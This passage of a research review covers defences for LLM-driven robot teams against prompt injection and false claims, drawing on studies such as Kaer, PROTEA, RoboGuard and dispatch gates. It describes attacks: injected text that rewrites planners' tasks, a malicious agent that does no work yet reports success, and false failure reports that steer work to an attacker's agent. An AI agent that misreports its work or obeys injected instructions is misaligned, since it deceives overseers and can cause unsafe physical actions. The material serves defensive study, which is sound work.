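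The researchers tried eleven more texts, with one run each. Seven targeted the planner. All seven changed its list of subtasks, and four replaced the real plan entirely. The other four texts targeted the shared memory. Bob never performed a forbidden action in these runs, but in one it stopped working for a time, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants delay.

A twelfth text presented the forbidden action as part of Bob's own job. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four, but led to a forbidden action in only one. That action came 13 steps after the team had finished its task, when Bob had no order left to follow. The researchers suggest ending the run as soon as the task is complete. In a warehouse, an idle robot could get an order to park and wait. The study didn't test giving each robot its own memory, which might close the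 remaining route, but the robots would lose what their teammates had learned about the surroundings.

A fixed task description helps most when a false claim contradicts it. It helps less if the order is to hold the crate until someone approves its release, because a false approval appears to satisfy that order, just as it satisfied the safety rule at the door. The order should therefore require that the release appear in the warehouse records.

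The task description also needs protection. In tests with one robot, researchers inserted text meant to make it carry out a forbidden sequence of four steps. The robot completed an average of 45% of the steps when the text was in the task description and 15% when it was in the observations. Outsiders should therefore be unable to write to the task description, either directly or through a door robot that turns requests into tasks.

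### Fixing the plan before reading reports

A stronger version of this idea fixes the whole plan in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a software agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the paper's plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of actions before it reads anything untrusted, so later text can't add an action. This is a form of control-flow integrity, which means keeping a program on the paths its designer intended.

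The content of each action can still change. In one of their examples, an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't make it email anyone else, but can alter the email's text. A robot with a fixed plan to ask which crate a driver wants and then fetch it can't be diverted to another job, but can be made to fetch the wrong crate. The pattern also gives no protection if the request the model plans from contains the attacker's words.

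In their dual-model pattern, which resembles the split suggested for the door robot, one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and another plans without seeing that text. Ordinary software stores the first model's results under names such as "location 1", which the planner can use without seeing the results. In a simpler pattern, isolated models each read one document and return only yes or no. In a robot team, each model would read one robot's report and answer whether aisle 4 is blocked. A malicious report could falsify that one answer but couldn't introduce a new task.

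A fixed plan can also have branches. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe agents that write a complete program before running it on untrusted data. A delivery program, for example, could include a second route to use if the first is blocked. Branching plans suit routine warehouse work, where most problems are familiar, but they won't have a branch for a problem the planner didn't predict.

### What a team loses without reports

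When a robot drops its load, the planner can't predict where it will fall, so it needs feedback to make a new plan. Morrison Orozco, Nayak and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of feedback about failed actions in LLaMAR, the system they designed. Two simulated robots completed 45% of household tasks with a planner, an actor and a verifier. Adding a model that worked out why an action had failed and suggested a correction raised this to 66%. Without that model, the actor tended to repeat a failed action until time ran out.

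SmartLLM, a system that makes a plan and then carries it out, completed only 11%. Some of that gap probably has other causes, because SmartLLM was designed for robots that know their whole surroundings, and these robots didn't. All these tests used GPT-4V, a 2023 model. A newer model would probably recover from more failures, but it still couldn't route robots around an unreported obstacle.

The software tested in *When Prompts Control Robots* left out the correcting model, so the results don't show what an attacker could do with false reports of failed actions, the kind of report a planner most needs to act on.

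### Kaer: fixed reports and limited repairs

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lets a planner respond to failures without reading what the failing agent writes. The system is for software agents, but the method could work for robots. The planner starts with a short plan based on the user's order, a trusted list of agents and the permissions for the task. If an agent can't finish a step, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing input or a refused request. The planner receives only the standard description of that reason.

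The planner can then repair the plan with seven operations. It can run a step again, change its instruction, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. It can't alter completed steps. Ordinary code checks the whole revised plan before anything runs. For each step *j*, the permissions *C*ⱼ must satisfy

*C*ⱼ ⊆ *A*ⱼ ∩ (*T* ∪ *X*ⱼ)

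where *A*ⱼ is what the assigned agent can do, *T* is what the task allows and *X*ⱼ is anything extra the user has approved for that step and agent. The code also checks that each agent's results go only to agents allowed to receive them. After a set number of failures, the system abandons the task, so an agent can't keep it replanning forever.

The researchers built 14 tasks with obstacles that the first plan couldn't account for, and combined them with 14 attack goals. The agent that read files for the team was malicious. They ran each system with each model 820 times under attack and 70 times without. The undefended system was Magentic-One, whose planner reads every agent's reply. ControlValve, an earlier defence, adds control-flow integrity to Magentic-One. Before work starts, it fixes which agents may act in which order and writes rules for the instructions they may receive. The rates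 below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in that order.

| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0%, 47.8%, 50.1% | 91.4%, 78.6%, 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8%, 80.4%, 78.7% | 54.3%, 34.3%, 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7%, 76.3%, 72.3% | 74.3%, 60.0%, 51.4% |
| Kaer with fixed failure reports | 92.3%, 88.0%, 79.9% | 64.3%, 65.7%, 41.4% |

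ControlValve often blocked steps whose need became clear only after work had begun. When the researchers removed its rules about instructions but kept the fixed order of agents, the share of ordinary runs completed with Terra rose from 34.3% to 68.6%, but the share of attacks blocked fell from 80.4% to 59.1%.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the form of the failure report. Fixed reports blocked 8 to 17 percentage points more attacks, but with two of the models they also caused a drop of about 10 points in the share of ordinary runs completed. With both GPT models, Kaer could solve the same 8 of the 14 tasks. Most of the other six required a detail that the fixed reports could not express, such as where to find missing data.

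A robot team would run into this limit immediately, because a report that an aisle is blocked is useless if it doesn't say which aisle. The report could include an aisle number chosen from the site map. Kaer's agents can choose from 12 failure reasons, so a site with 20 aisles would have at most 240 combinations of one reason and one aisle. Before deployment, a builder could run all of them through the planner to see what a robot could achieve by sending each one falsely, which would be impossible with free text.

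A malicious agent can still lie in fixed reports. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful attack on Kaer was for the malicious agent to do no work and report success, which spoiled the final result in 34% of attempts. The planner received no indication that anything had failed. In 23% of attempts at a different goal, the agent falsely reported that it lacked the ability to do a step, and the planner gave the step to the agent the attacker wanted. Some attacks bypassed the planner by putting instructions in a result that the next agent read.

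Mallick and colleagues added a model that compared each result reported as successful with the instruction for that step. The model could only accept the result or return one of the fixed failure reasons, so an agent that fooled it gained no new way to influence the planner. When the malicious agent always reported success, this check raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models. It also caught unintentional mistakes, and with DeepSeek the number of ordinary runs completed rose from 29 to 38 out of 70.

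### Requiring evidence for a new plan

A robot team can often check a report of success with a camera or a scale, which is better than relying on another model's opinion. Huang and colleagues want such evidence and any authorisation attached to reports to the planner too.

*Know Your Body* (2026) describes a reviewer model that decides whether a robot has completed a step. The reviewer receives fixed success criteria, observations and a record of what the robot's controls did, but not the planner's strategy or its account of what happened. The reviewer must cite current evidence to pass a step, and the step doesn't pass if something blocks the camera's view. However, the planner and reviewer may use the same cameras, so a false label on the crate could mislead both.

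Evidence can also become outdated after the planner has used it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) presents PlanFence, which tracks the records behind each plan made by software agents. Before a protected action, it requests the current versions from the records' owners. If a record has changed since the planner used it, PlanFence requests a new plan, and if evidence is missing or invalid, it blocks the action. The new plan must have its own evidence, so the software can't attach the latest record to the old plan. This would catch a morning plan that still ordered the crate's transfer after the planner's memory had recorded that the supervisor withdrew the release.

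For physical obstacles, the evidence comes from robots that inspect the reported locations. In Verify-Adapt-Hold, Bin Khalid and Min's method for containing false obstacle reports, a report never changes the trusted map. The model that assigns inspections receives the reported locations and the robots' scans, but not the outsider's original message. When any robot sees that a reported spot is clear, ordinary code updates the routes and shortens the detours. The code calls the model again only when an inspection is finished, when an unchecked report leaves a robot with no route, or when all deliveries are done and some spots remain unchecked.

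Verify-Adapt-Hold was less successful when false reports made the robots' destinations appear sealed off. A planner that accepted the reports could find no route, so the job could not be completed. Verify-Adapt-Hold did complete it, but delayed inspection until a robot had no way through. In teams of six and nine, sending inspectors immediately was faster. A report that would make a job impossible is therefore worth checking early, even if no robot has reached the spot.

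### Reviewing the revised plan

A planner can respond badly to a report even after the evidence for it has been checked, so the revised plan needs its own review. Ordinary software can do this when the rules are precise. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, a 2026 paper on factory robots, software compares each plan with automata, which are formal descriptions of the allowed sequences of events. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the rule and the events that broke it, and has a fixed number of attempts to correct the plan. In one example, the faulty plan would have had a robot move a part before another part was out of the way. Such checks are dependable, but they cover only hazards for which someone has written a rule.

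*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for hazards without such rules. Its software first filters the description of the surroundings, keeping only objects that the plan involves. A judge model then examines one action at a time, along with the earlier actions and the current state of the relevant objects. If the judge classifies the action as safe, another model call predicts how the action will change the surroundings, and the software stores the new state for the next step. This is meant to catch harm spread over several innocent-looking actions, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying it into a coffee maker.

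To test this, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into 750 household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a single review of the whole plan. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught.

| Judge model | Whole plan: precision, recall | Step by step: precision, recall |
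|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2%, 94.0% | 80.7%, 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3%, 85.5% | 75.4%, 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9%, 95.5% | 68.9%, 94.6% |

For these three models, step-by-step review caught about the same share of harmful plans but raised many more false alarms. The size of the increase follows from

false alarms = (harmful plans) × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Both methods reviewed the same plans, so the number of harmful plans cancels out in the comparison. False alarms increased about 2.2 times with GPT-4o-mini, 5.9 times with Grok-3-mini and 8.5 times with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges flagged actions that looked suspicious on their own, such as walking towards a bin, and some that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels.

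Step-by-step review helped more with models that were poor at judging whole plans. When reviewing whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and reviewing each step generally raised it further. The improvement was particularly large for plans in which the robot threw away something important, such as keys or a phone.

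A builder with a capable judge should probably start with whole-plan review, which takes one model call. PROTEA needs up to two calls per action, or about 40 for a 20-step plan. All six judges are now old, so the builder should repeat the comparison with the current model and the site's own plans, including many harmless ones. Attacks are rare in normal operation, so most alarms could be false even if the judge had high precision on a test set full of harmful plans.

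PROTEA also assumes that the judge has an accurate description of the surroundings. If that description includes a false approval, handing over the crate looks like ordinary work however the judge reviews the plan. The judge needs the release record itself, or a rule that no sealed crate may change carriers without one. The judge reviews only predicted results, so a robot still needs a check when it moves, in case something has changed since the review.

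### What each report should be able to change

The planner has to respond to blocked aisles and dropped loads, so it can't ignore reports. It can follow the same rule as for messages between robots, acting on warnings immediately but on permissions only once there is evidence to support them.

| Report | What it can change immediately | What has to wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle blocked | Routes of robots about to enter it, using other permitted aisles | Closing the aisle for the rest of the shift |
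| Load dropped | Nearby robots slow down or stop, and one goes to look | Assigning another robot to pick up the load |
| Step finished | The planner can prepare the next step | Starting a step that depends on the result |
| Robot unable to continue | Unstarted jobs go to other permitted robots | Moving cargo that the robot already holds |
| Crate approved for transfer | Nothing | The transfer, until the release is in the records |

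This division is an inference from the evidence, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole on a robot team. Its main weakness is that an attacker can still delay robots by sending them on detours and inspections, so the planner needs to limit how many changes one source can cause before a person reviews them. Hazard reports should still be able to stop a robot after that limit, because a robot that has reported three false obstacles may be right about the fourth.

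In the crate example, the planner would receive the visitor's claim as a request and leave the crate with Carrier 1. A captured Carrier 1 could instead falsely report that its motor had failed, the same trick that worked against Kaer in 23% of attempts. Giving its work to Carrier 2 would normally be a sensible repair, so the check on the revised plan has to require a release for every transfer of a sealed crate, even from a broken-down robot. If the motor really has failed, the crate stays where it is until the supervisor enters a release.

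## Action dispatch: checking each command before the robot moves

Checks on messages and plans can't stop a captured Carrier 1 from quietly putting down the sealed crate. But the robot must send a command to its gripper to do so, and a dispatch gate outside the language model can refuse that command. The gate is also the last chance to stop a robot from acting on a false claim that the whole team has accepted.

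A rule in the robot's prompt can't replace a check on each command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt can't serve as an enforcement point, because a model obeys it only with some probability and leaves no reliable record of the decision. Training models to propose fewer forbidden actions still helps, since the check then has fewer to block.

### Five checks before each command

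Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, built a gate of this kind for teams of two robots. A language model reads the request and writes a plan, in which each step names a robot, one of its skills and any details the skill needs, such as a destination. The model has no connection to the robots' controls. Only a program called the Robot Orchestrator can send commands. It checks the whole plan first and gives the model one chance to correct it. Then it checks each step again just before sending it:

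1. The robot has the skill. A plan can't make a wheeled carrier fly.
2. The details are valid and match the request. If a user names a destination that isn't on the map, the planner may not replace it with one that is.
3. The step comes next in the workflow. A carrier may not leave before another robot has loaded it.
4. The robot's current state permits the step. A robot that is out of service gets no commands.
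5. Any value that arises only at run time is present and valid. A rover may not set off towards an injured person until a drone has reported where the person is.

Reviewing a plan before work starts isn't enough, because some values are known only once the plan is running. The injured person's location is unknown when the model writes the plan, so the plan contains only a name for it. The orchestrator looks up the coordinates when the rover is due to leave. When the drone's report was corrupt, a planner without the gate tried to estimate the location from the surrounding text.

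Checking the plan against the user's request catches a mistake that became harder to notice as the model received more information. One user asked for a red cube to be carried to a rooftop helipad, which wasn't on the map. Without a list of skills, the model invented a skill. When its prompt included the skills, places and rules, it sent the cube to an ordinary drop-off point instead. Every name in that plan was real, so a check that only looked up names would have passed it.

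### Showing the rules and enforcing them

Liu and colleagues tested the information in the planner's prompt separately from enforcement by the software. They ran GPT-5.4 mini in four conditions. The first prompt had no list of skills, the second listed the skills and permitted places, and the third added the workflow rules. The fourth condition used the third prompt and added the gate.

In one testbed, a simulated drone searched for an injured person and a rover drove to the location. In the other, a humanoid loaded objects onto a four-legged robot, and software stood in for both machines. Each testbed had 12 ordinary missions and 8 with an injected fault. The faults in the drone simulation were four unavailable robots, two destinations outside the permitted area, one corrupt location report and one failed detection.

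The table shows the share of planned steps that were invalid but were still sent as commands. The brackets show 95% intervals, roughly the range of true rates consistent with the results.

| Condition | Drone and rover | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No list of skills | 53% (39–67%) | 94% (81–98%) |
| Skills and places in the prompt | 23% (14–37%) | 29% (17–46%) |
| Workflow rules in the prompt too | 23% (14–37%) | 26% (14–42%) |
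| Same prompt, with the gate | 0% (0–8%) | 0% (0–10%) |

In the simulation, giving the planner the list of skills raised the share of steps that used real skills with valid details from 51% to 96%. Adding the workflow rules to the prompt made no further difference to wrong dispatches there, but enforcing the rules eliminated wrong dispatches.

In both testbeds, the gate blocked all eight faults and no valid commands. With so few faults, the confidence interval for the block rate runs from 68% to 100%. Without the gate, all eight invalid commands in the simulation were sent, and six made a robot move. One rover, sent to a destination outside the permitted area, kept driving towards it until the mission timed out after 300 seconds. The other two commands caused no movement only because the navigation software happened to reject their malformed coordinates.

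A model may write a different plan each time, so the gated runs could have had better plans by luck. To rule this out, the researchers took one plan per mission from the second testbed and ran each plan with and without the gate. Wrong dispatches fell from 9 of 35 steps to none.

They also ran two trials on real robots with the request "bring me the red cube". When the person stood near the humanoid, it handed over the cube directly. When the person stood across the room, the humanoid loaded the cube onto the four-legged robot, and the gate kept that robot from leaving until loading had finished. The trials differed only in where the person stood, so they show that the design can run real robots, but not how it handles faults on them.

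### Faults are not attacks

Nobody in these tests was trying to get past the gate, and all eight faults were of kinds its checks covered. The result therefore shows that the gate enforced its rules, but not that those rules would cover whatever an attacker tried. No new plan could have fixed any of the faults, so the tests also don't show how often a team finds another way to do the job after a refusal.

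In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested a gate against attacks meant to change a robot's mission without making it dangerous, such as by redirecting a delivery to another room. A gate that checked only for collisions and speed would allow this. An operator first signs a record of the mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and expiry time. The gate compares every action with this record and tracks where each value came from. Text on a sign can therefore affect what the model proposes, but it can't change the destination the operator signed.

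In 240 trials, the planners proposed an unauthorised action 109 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 19% of its trials and Qwen2.5 7B in about 72%. The gate rejected all 109, and its decisions don't depend on which model proposed the action. But the evidence on false blocks is limited, because the researchers tested only seven legitimate actions (all accepted) and used written action descriptions, with no real or simulated robot.

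The signed record also makes this result relevant to false claims, because a visitor can't change it even by persuading every model in the team. In the earlier calculation for the crate team, dispatch stopped nothing, and 30% of outside attacks ended in a forbidden transfer. A gate that blocked 95% of unapproved transfers would cut this to 1.5%. The rate for an attacker inside the team would fall from about 38% to 1.9%, because that attacker has to pass the gate too.

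### Where the rules come from

Hand-written rules suit a warehouse where robots have a few skills and the builder knows the worst outcomes. They are harder to write for a home or a building site, where an ordinary action can be dangerous because of what is nearby. Three other designs use a language model for part of the work.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. RoboGuard's builder writes broad rules, such as not harming anyone and staying out of hazardous areas. A separate language model, which never reads the user's words, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific ones in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules. If the plan breaks any of them, the software substitutes a plan that doesn't.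 In a trial on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about them. When the robot found a person, the language model wrote a rule that kept the robot from driving into them.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which relies more on people. A model lists the hazards in a command, and software matches each hazard to a template with conditions that people wrote. Ordinary code then authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. An authorised command gets a safety contract, which states what must always be true, what must be true before a particular action, and what must cause an immediate halt. After a halt, the monitor rejects every action, so the planner can't override the halt.

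In *RoboSafe* (2025), a guard model writes short logical tests for each action and a Python program runs them. A test might block a robot from switching on a microwave that has a fork inside. Other tests check recent steps, for example to ensure that a robot turns off a stove soon after turning it on. If the robot has missed a step, the system adds it to the plan.

| Design | Who writes the specific rule | Unsafe tasks carried out or accepted | Safe tasks completed or accepted |
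|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | A model, from broad human rules | 2.3%, down from 92.3% without it | 100%, the same as without it |
| SafeGate | People, in templates that a model selects | 0% | 92.8% |
| RoboSafe | A model, for each action | 4.8%, down from 84.1% without it | 89.0%, down from 96.2% without it |

Readers can't use the table to rank the designs, because each paper used its own tasks. Obi and colleagues also ran RoboGuard on their 230 tasks, where it accepted 39% of the unsafe commands and only 74.7% of the safe ones. In a separate test in a household simulator, RoboGuard authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, including every task whose danger came from missing information or a later consequence. A gate's success rate therefore applies only to the kinds of hazard in the test.

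SafeGate's perfect score also comes from its decisions about commands before any planning, so it isn't evidence about the safety contracts at dispatch. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for those contracts on a real robot.

When a model writes the rules, the quality of its reasoning limits the protection. RoboGuard's enforcement software always applies the rules it receives, so RoboGuard's failures came from missing or wrong rules. Attack success rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the rule-writing model was prevented from reasoning step by step. An attacker who could read the guard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. These tests used models that are now old, and a current model would probably miss fewer hazards.

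RoboSafe was weaker on long tasks. Robots using it made and carried out a safe plan only 32% of the time, though that was four times the rate without it. ThinkSafe, a rival guard in the same study, cut the share of hazardous tasks that robots completed to 7.6%, but it also blocked so much that they completed only 24.1% of ordinary household tasks.

A gate doesn't have to reduce useful work, though. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions could raise software agents' success rate, because those actions would have silently corrupted data the task needed. Likewise, blocking a command that would give a crate to the wrong robot could prevent a failed delivery.

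The builder can write the rule for a crate release without a model, because the code only has to look for an entry in the warehouse records. Models are more useful for spotting hazards that nobody listed. It would be sensible to let the rules they write forbid actions, but never permit something a fixed rule forbids.

### Limits on place, speed and force

Some limits apply regardless of what anyone says about the job. These include a geofence, which is a software boundary the robot may not cross, and limits on its speed and on how hard it can push or grip. The robot's control software can enforce these continuously, even if the gate has approved the command.

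A geofence has to leave room for braking. If a cart travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and slows at rate *a*, its stopping distance is

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs about 1.4 metres to stop. At half that speed it needs about 0.4 metres. A lower speed cap near people therefore reduces the risk from every command, including those the gate wrongly approves.

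Robots can also endanger each other even when each path is acceptable on its own. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) describes a geometric check of the whole team's paths. If two paths conflict, the software reports the location to the planners so they can change the part that failed.

A robot needs permission checks as well as physical limits. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a simulated excavator. Across 32 movements, a gate with only physical checks let the machine reach an unauthorised place eight times. A gate with only permission checks allowed 16 breaches of a speed limit or a zone reserved for workers. A gate with both sets of checks allowed neither.

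The full design also rechecks permission when the command goes out, in case that permission has changed since approval. Each approval covers one exact movement and works only once. In one test, the operator closed a dumping site half a second after approval. With the gates that didn't recheck permission, the robot tipped the full load into the closed site, while with the full design it held the load until the site reopened.

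These checks need some tolerance, because a machine moves slightly while it waits. A version that required the excavator's position to match the approved one exactly rejected 24 of 120 legitimate commands. With a small allowance for drift, the full design accepted all 120 and still blocked every unauthorised command in the attack tests. The checks took a median of half a millisecond, so such checks needn't slow a robot noticeably.

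These checks work only if every motor command passes through the gate. If the planner can also reach the control software directly, an attacker can bypass the gate. Separate hardware in front of the motors, like the chips Gandhi and colleagues designed for quarantine, would make it much harder for someone who captures the robot to switch off the gate.

### Approval by a person

A person can judge cases that no rule covers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions but warns that it adds cost and delay. If a site sent 2,000 commands a day and a person took 20 seconds over each, approvals would take about 11 hours a day. People who approve that many commands would probably stop reading them.

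Chepuri and Srivastava require more approvals for riskier actions. Driving along a public corridor needs approval from one operator, who has already signed the mission. Entering a restricted area also needs a supervisor's approval, and handling hazardous material may need approval from several people. The gate sets the risk level from the action itself, so the model can't lower it by describing the action differently. An approval should also name the exact action and expire soon, so that a robot allowed into one room can't use the same approval to enter every restricted room.

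The approver needs evidence from outside the robots' conversation. If the screen repeats the robots' incorrect conclusion that the supervisor has released the crate, the approver may allow the transfer because of the same error. A better screen would show the crate number, the receiving robot and the release record, or a clear notice that there is no release.

A system also cannot be relied on to detect when it needs more information. SafeGate requested more information for only 28% of the commands that its researchers had labelled ambiguous. A fixed rule should always require a person's approval for a few serious acts, such as opening a sealed crate or switching off a safety device.

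### What the gate can't check

A gate compares a command with rules and records, so it fails when a harmful command satisfies the rules or when the records are wrong. In the crate example, the gate might or might not stop the command.

Suppose the visitor's false approval has convinced all three robots and the planner. The planner sends Carrier 1 to the handoff area, and the gate allows this because carriers may go there. Carrier 1's software then sends a command to release the crate. The gate looks up the crate number in the warehouse records, finds no release by the supervisor and refuses the command. It also refuses Carrier 2's command to take the crate. The gate would still refuse Carrier 1's command if an attacker had taken over the robot, provided the gate runs on hardware the attacker doesn't control.

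Now suppose the gate reads the team's own status list because the builder wanted to avoid connecting it to the warehouse records. Carrier 1 has already reported the crate as "cleared", which changed the crate's status to "released". The transfer now passes all five of Liu and colleagues' checks, and the gate sends the commands as designed. Reading the warehouse records would prevent this, unless an attacker had stolen the supervisor's password and entered a release. The gate therefore needs records that only authorised people can edit.

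Sensors can cause the same problem. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a robot whose positioning system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103. The gate would correctly apply the rules for Room 101 and approve an action in the wrong place. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that RoboGuard fails if its map is badly wrong.

Even with accurate records, a robot can be given a false reason for a permitted action. The site's rule restricts who holds the crate, not where its carrier goes. A visitor could claim that the supervisor wants to inspect the crate at the entrance, and every command to take it there would follow the rule. The visitor could then pick up the crate without any robot releasing it. The builder could forbid sealed crates near the entrance but can't anticipate every such trick, so the checks on messages and planner reports have to catch the false reason.

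A gate can also cover false reports and approvals, which involve no movement, if it treats sending a message as an action. In the design Huang and colleagues describe, a robot's model produces its action and any message in the same step, so the software could send both through the gate. The gate could then block an "approved" message unless the records contained an approval. To do this reliably, it would need fixed message types, like those suggested for the entry robot.

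### What a refusal should do physically

If the gate refuses to let a parked cart leave, the cart stays where it is, but a robot that loses permission while moving has to account for its speed, load and surroundings. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore separates filtering plans in advance from monitoring and recovery while a robot works.

The excavator tests measured this difference. When the operator closed the dumping site while the loaded machine was turning, one version of the gate froze the machine's target position. The machine swung back by up to 24.9 degrees, pushed its drive to its limit and took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. A planned stop brought it to rest within 2.1 seconds, with almost no backswing and about three quarters of the normal maximum torque.

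If the operator closed the site while the machine was already dumping, a planned stop did worse than freezing. It let up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil fall into the closed site, compared with up to 0.24 for freezing and up to 1.23 without any check after dispatch. The software took a median of 142 milliseconds to work out the stop, and the simulator paused during that time. A real machine would keep moving, so the builder should calculate suitable stops in advance or allow for the extra distance.

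Other robots need other responses. The following suggestions are untested.

| Robot | Why an immediate stop may be a bad idea | Better default |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cart | It may block an exit | Brake, then move aside if the path is clear |
| Carrier with a load | It may drop the load or block an aisle | Keep hold of the load, slow down and pull over |
| Drone | It can't stay in the air for long | Hover briefly, then land at a reserved spot |
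| Escort for hazardous cargo | The cargo may continue without protection | Stop the cargo too, stay with it and call a person |

The gate has to permit these responses even when it refuses everything else. SafeGate's permanent halt would be dangerous for a flying drone if it also blocked the landing command. Liu and colleagues gave their drone and rover a separate workflow for aborting a mission. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe place and asking for help. If the gate itself crashes, only these actions should remain available, and the software must never send the model's commands straight to the motors.

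An attacker may also want the robots to stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studied false spoken safety alerts, which made robots halt because their models had learned to heed such warnings. Filtering out the words would also make the robots ignore a worker who shouted a real warning. A robot should therefore still stop, then use its own sensors to look for the hazard and call a person if the alerts continue. The gate can't determine whether the alert was true, but it can let the robot restart without anyone having to switch off a safety rule.

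### Keeping the rules up to date

A gate with no rule for a new skill can either block it or let it through. Blocking is the safer default, but then someone has to write a rule for each new skill before anyone can use it. Altaweel and colleagues point out that formal safety rules require knowledge that builders may not have, and that rules written for one setting often don't fit another.

The work of setting rules can grow faster than the number of skills, because the order of actions matters. Liu and colleagues' drone and rover had six skills in total, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. A team with 30 skills has 870. Most pairs don't need a rule, but someone has to decide which ones do. Liu and colleagues leave open how well their method will scale beyond small, hand-written lists of skills.

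Generating the rules in the prompt and the gate from the same file solved one maintenance problem. With separate copies, the planner might follow an old rule while the gate enforced a new one, and the gate would keep refusing the actions the robots proposed.

A missing rule is harder to detect, because the gate gives no sign that anything is wrong. In an early test by Chepuri and Srivastava, a robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission omitted that condition, so the gate accepted an unnecessary return. Once the mission included the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

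When SafeGate encounters an unfamiliar hazard, it does not continue until a user writes a template for it. This reveals gaps, but a user in a hurry might write a weak template to get the robot moving. Another person should review the template before it takes effect. RoboSafe automatically adds rules to its memory if their code runs without errors. This is risky because a rule can run without errors and still forbid the wrong thing or miss the hazard.

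Whenever a rule or skill changes, the builder can replay stored plans through the old and new gates, much as Liu and colleagues replayed identical plans with and without their gate. The stored plans should include ordinary jobs as well as known violations, so the builder can also see which legitimate commands the new rule would block. The rule file needs as much protection as the release records, because anyone who can edit it can allow the crate transfer without a release.

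## Choosing for teams that sense, carry cargo or hand off tasks

The best place for a defence depends partly on whether the harm is reversible. If a robot takes a crate to the wrong aisle, someone can usually bring it back, but photographing a patient can't be undone. The choice also depends on how serious a false block would be. Stopping a camera for a minute matters far more beside a patient who has fallen than in an empty corridor.

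A simple rule combines the two. Let *p* be the probability that a requested action is illegitimate, *H* the harm if it goes ahead, and *B* the cost of blocking it when it is legitimate. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means when

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If taking an improper photograph is 50 times as bad as delaying a proper one, the gate should refuse whenever the chance that a photograph is improper exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the blocked picture might have revealed a patient on the floor, the harm of blocking it (*B*) could be as large as the harm of allowing an improper one (*H*), and the threshold rises to 50%. *H* is low when the harm is reversible, because the harm lasts only until someone notices and corrects it. These figures are invented, and few sites could estimate the chance of an improper action (*p*) well, but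 the rule shows why the same gate may need to be stricter with cameras than with carts.

### Scores for each task

Huang and colleagues tested one task of each kind: sensing in a hospital, escorting hazardous cargo, and matching items to carriers before a handoff. The table shows these alongside their two patrol tasks. Each cell gives the action-spread score for an outside attacker, then an inside attacker, in both cases with safety rules in the robots' prompts.

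| Task | Team type | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (sensing) | Peer-to-peer | 0.40, 1.50 | 0.48, 1.20 | 0.76, 1.40 |
| Escort (cargo) | Peer-to-peer | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.32 | 0.87, 0.96 |
| Item matching (handoffs) | Planner-started | 0.45, 0.90 | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.22, 0.36 |
| Item matching (handoffs) | Planner-in-the-loop | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.13, 0.20 |
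| Warehouse patrol | Peer-to-peer | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.27, 0.56 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| Drone and ground patrol | Planner-started | 0.98, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.45 |
| Drone and ground patrol | Planner-in-the-loop | 0.16, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.10 |

Item matching mostly has lower scores than the hospital and escort tasks, but every matching team had a planner and the hospital and escort teams had none, so the difference could come from the planner, the task or both. The hospital scores are also higher because camera violations carry extra weight. These results therefore don't show that handoffs are safer than sensing or carrying cargo.

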